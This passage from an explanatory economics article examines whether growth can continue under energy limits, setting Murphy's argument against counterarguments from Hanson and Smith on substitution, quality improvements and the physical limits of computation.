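That last step is wrong. Suppose someone spends $1,000 a year on energy and $99,000 on other things. Later, the economy can make twice as much of everything else, but no more energy. The same person now spends $2,000 on the same energy and $198,000 on twice as many other goods, whose prices have not changed. Energy is still 1% of spending, but the person is much richer. Only the price of energy has risen, so this is not general inflation.

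The economist Robin Hanson gives the general version in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He writes people's well-being as

*U* = *E*^*a* × *N*^(1−*a*),

where *E* is energy, *N* is everything else and *a* is energy's share of spending. The share stays at *a* however large *N* becomes. If *a* is 5% and *N* grows tenfold while *E* stays fixed, *U* still grows by a factor of 8.9.

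Hanson's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so it is a valid counterexample to Murphy's logic but not a forecast. With the lower elasticity that Stern and Kander estimated for Sweden, energy would take a rising share of spending, and output would stop growing at about 190 times its present level. Murphy may therefore be right that growth ends, but it would end because energy became too expensive, whereas he argues that continued growth would require energy to become absurdly cheap.

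The economist Noah Smith is harsher on his blog Noahpinion. He notes that air is essential and limited, yet it is free and nobody has cornered the market in it. The comparison is imperfect because there is far more air than anyone wants to breathe, while people might want all the energy they could get. Smith argues more convincingly that anyone who tried to buy up all the energy would drive up its price while buying and would probably lose money.

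### Quality, services and computation

The two sides also disagree about what people would buy in such an economy. The professor pointed to his dessert, whose decorative swirls of syrup made it more valuable without using more ingredients. Better medicine, music or teaching could do the same on a larger scale. The syrup example didn't persuade Murphy, but he conceded afterwards that steady improvement in the quality of life would count as a kind of growth. He doubted only that it could continue at 2% a year for thousands of years. Smith thinks this gives up the whole argument, because economists already count better quality as growth.

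Computation has much more room to improve than motors or lamps. The professor imagined people living in virtual mansions, and Murphy replied that his university's supercomputer used 5 megawatts, about 50,000 times as much as a human body. But the physical limit leaves room for a larger improvement than that factor of 50,000. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips use perhaps 100,000 times the minimum for the same calculation. At 2.3% a year, using up that margin would take 500 years. Better software could add to the margin.

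Murphy also objected that some people would refuse to live in a virtual world. Smith and Hanson answer that this would not stop growth, because average living standards would keep rising as long as everyone else's did.

But neither Hanson nor Smith expects growth to last forever. Hanson thinks new designs will eventually bring ever smaller improvements. If virtual worlds improved by 4% a year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. Someone who valued them that much would accept a world half as good as today's in exchange for a one-in-two-billion chance of getting the future one. Hanson doubts that people could ever care so much about a better design. Smith suggests that people may one day find it easier to change their own desires than to keep producing more, and would stop growing the economy once they were satisfied.
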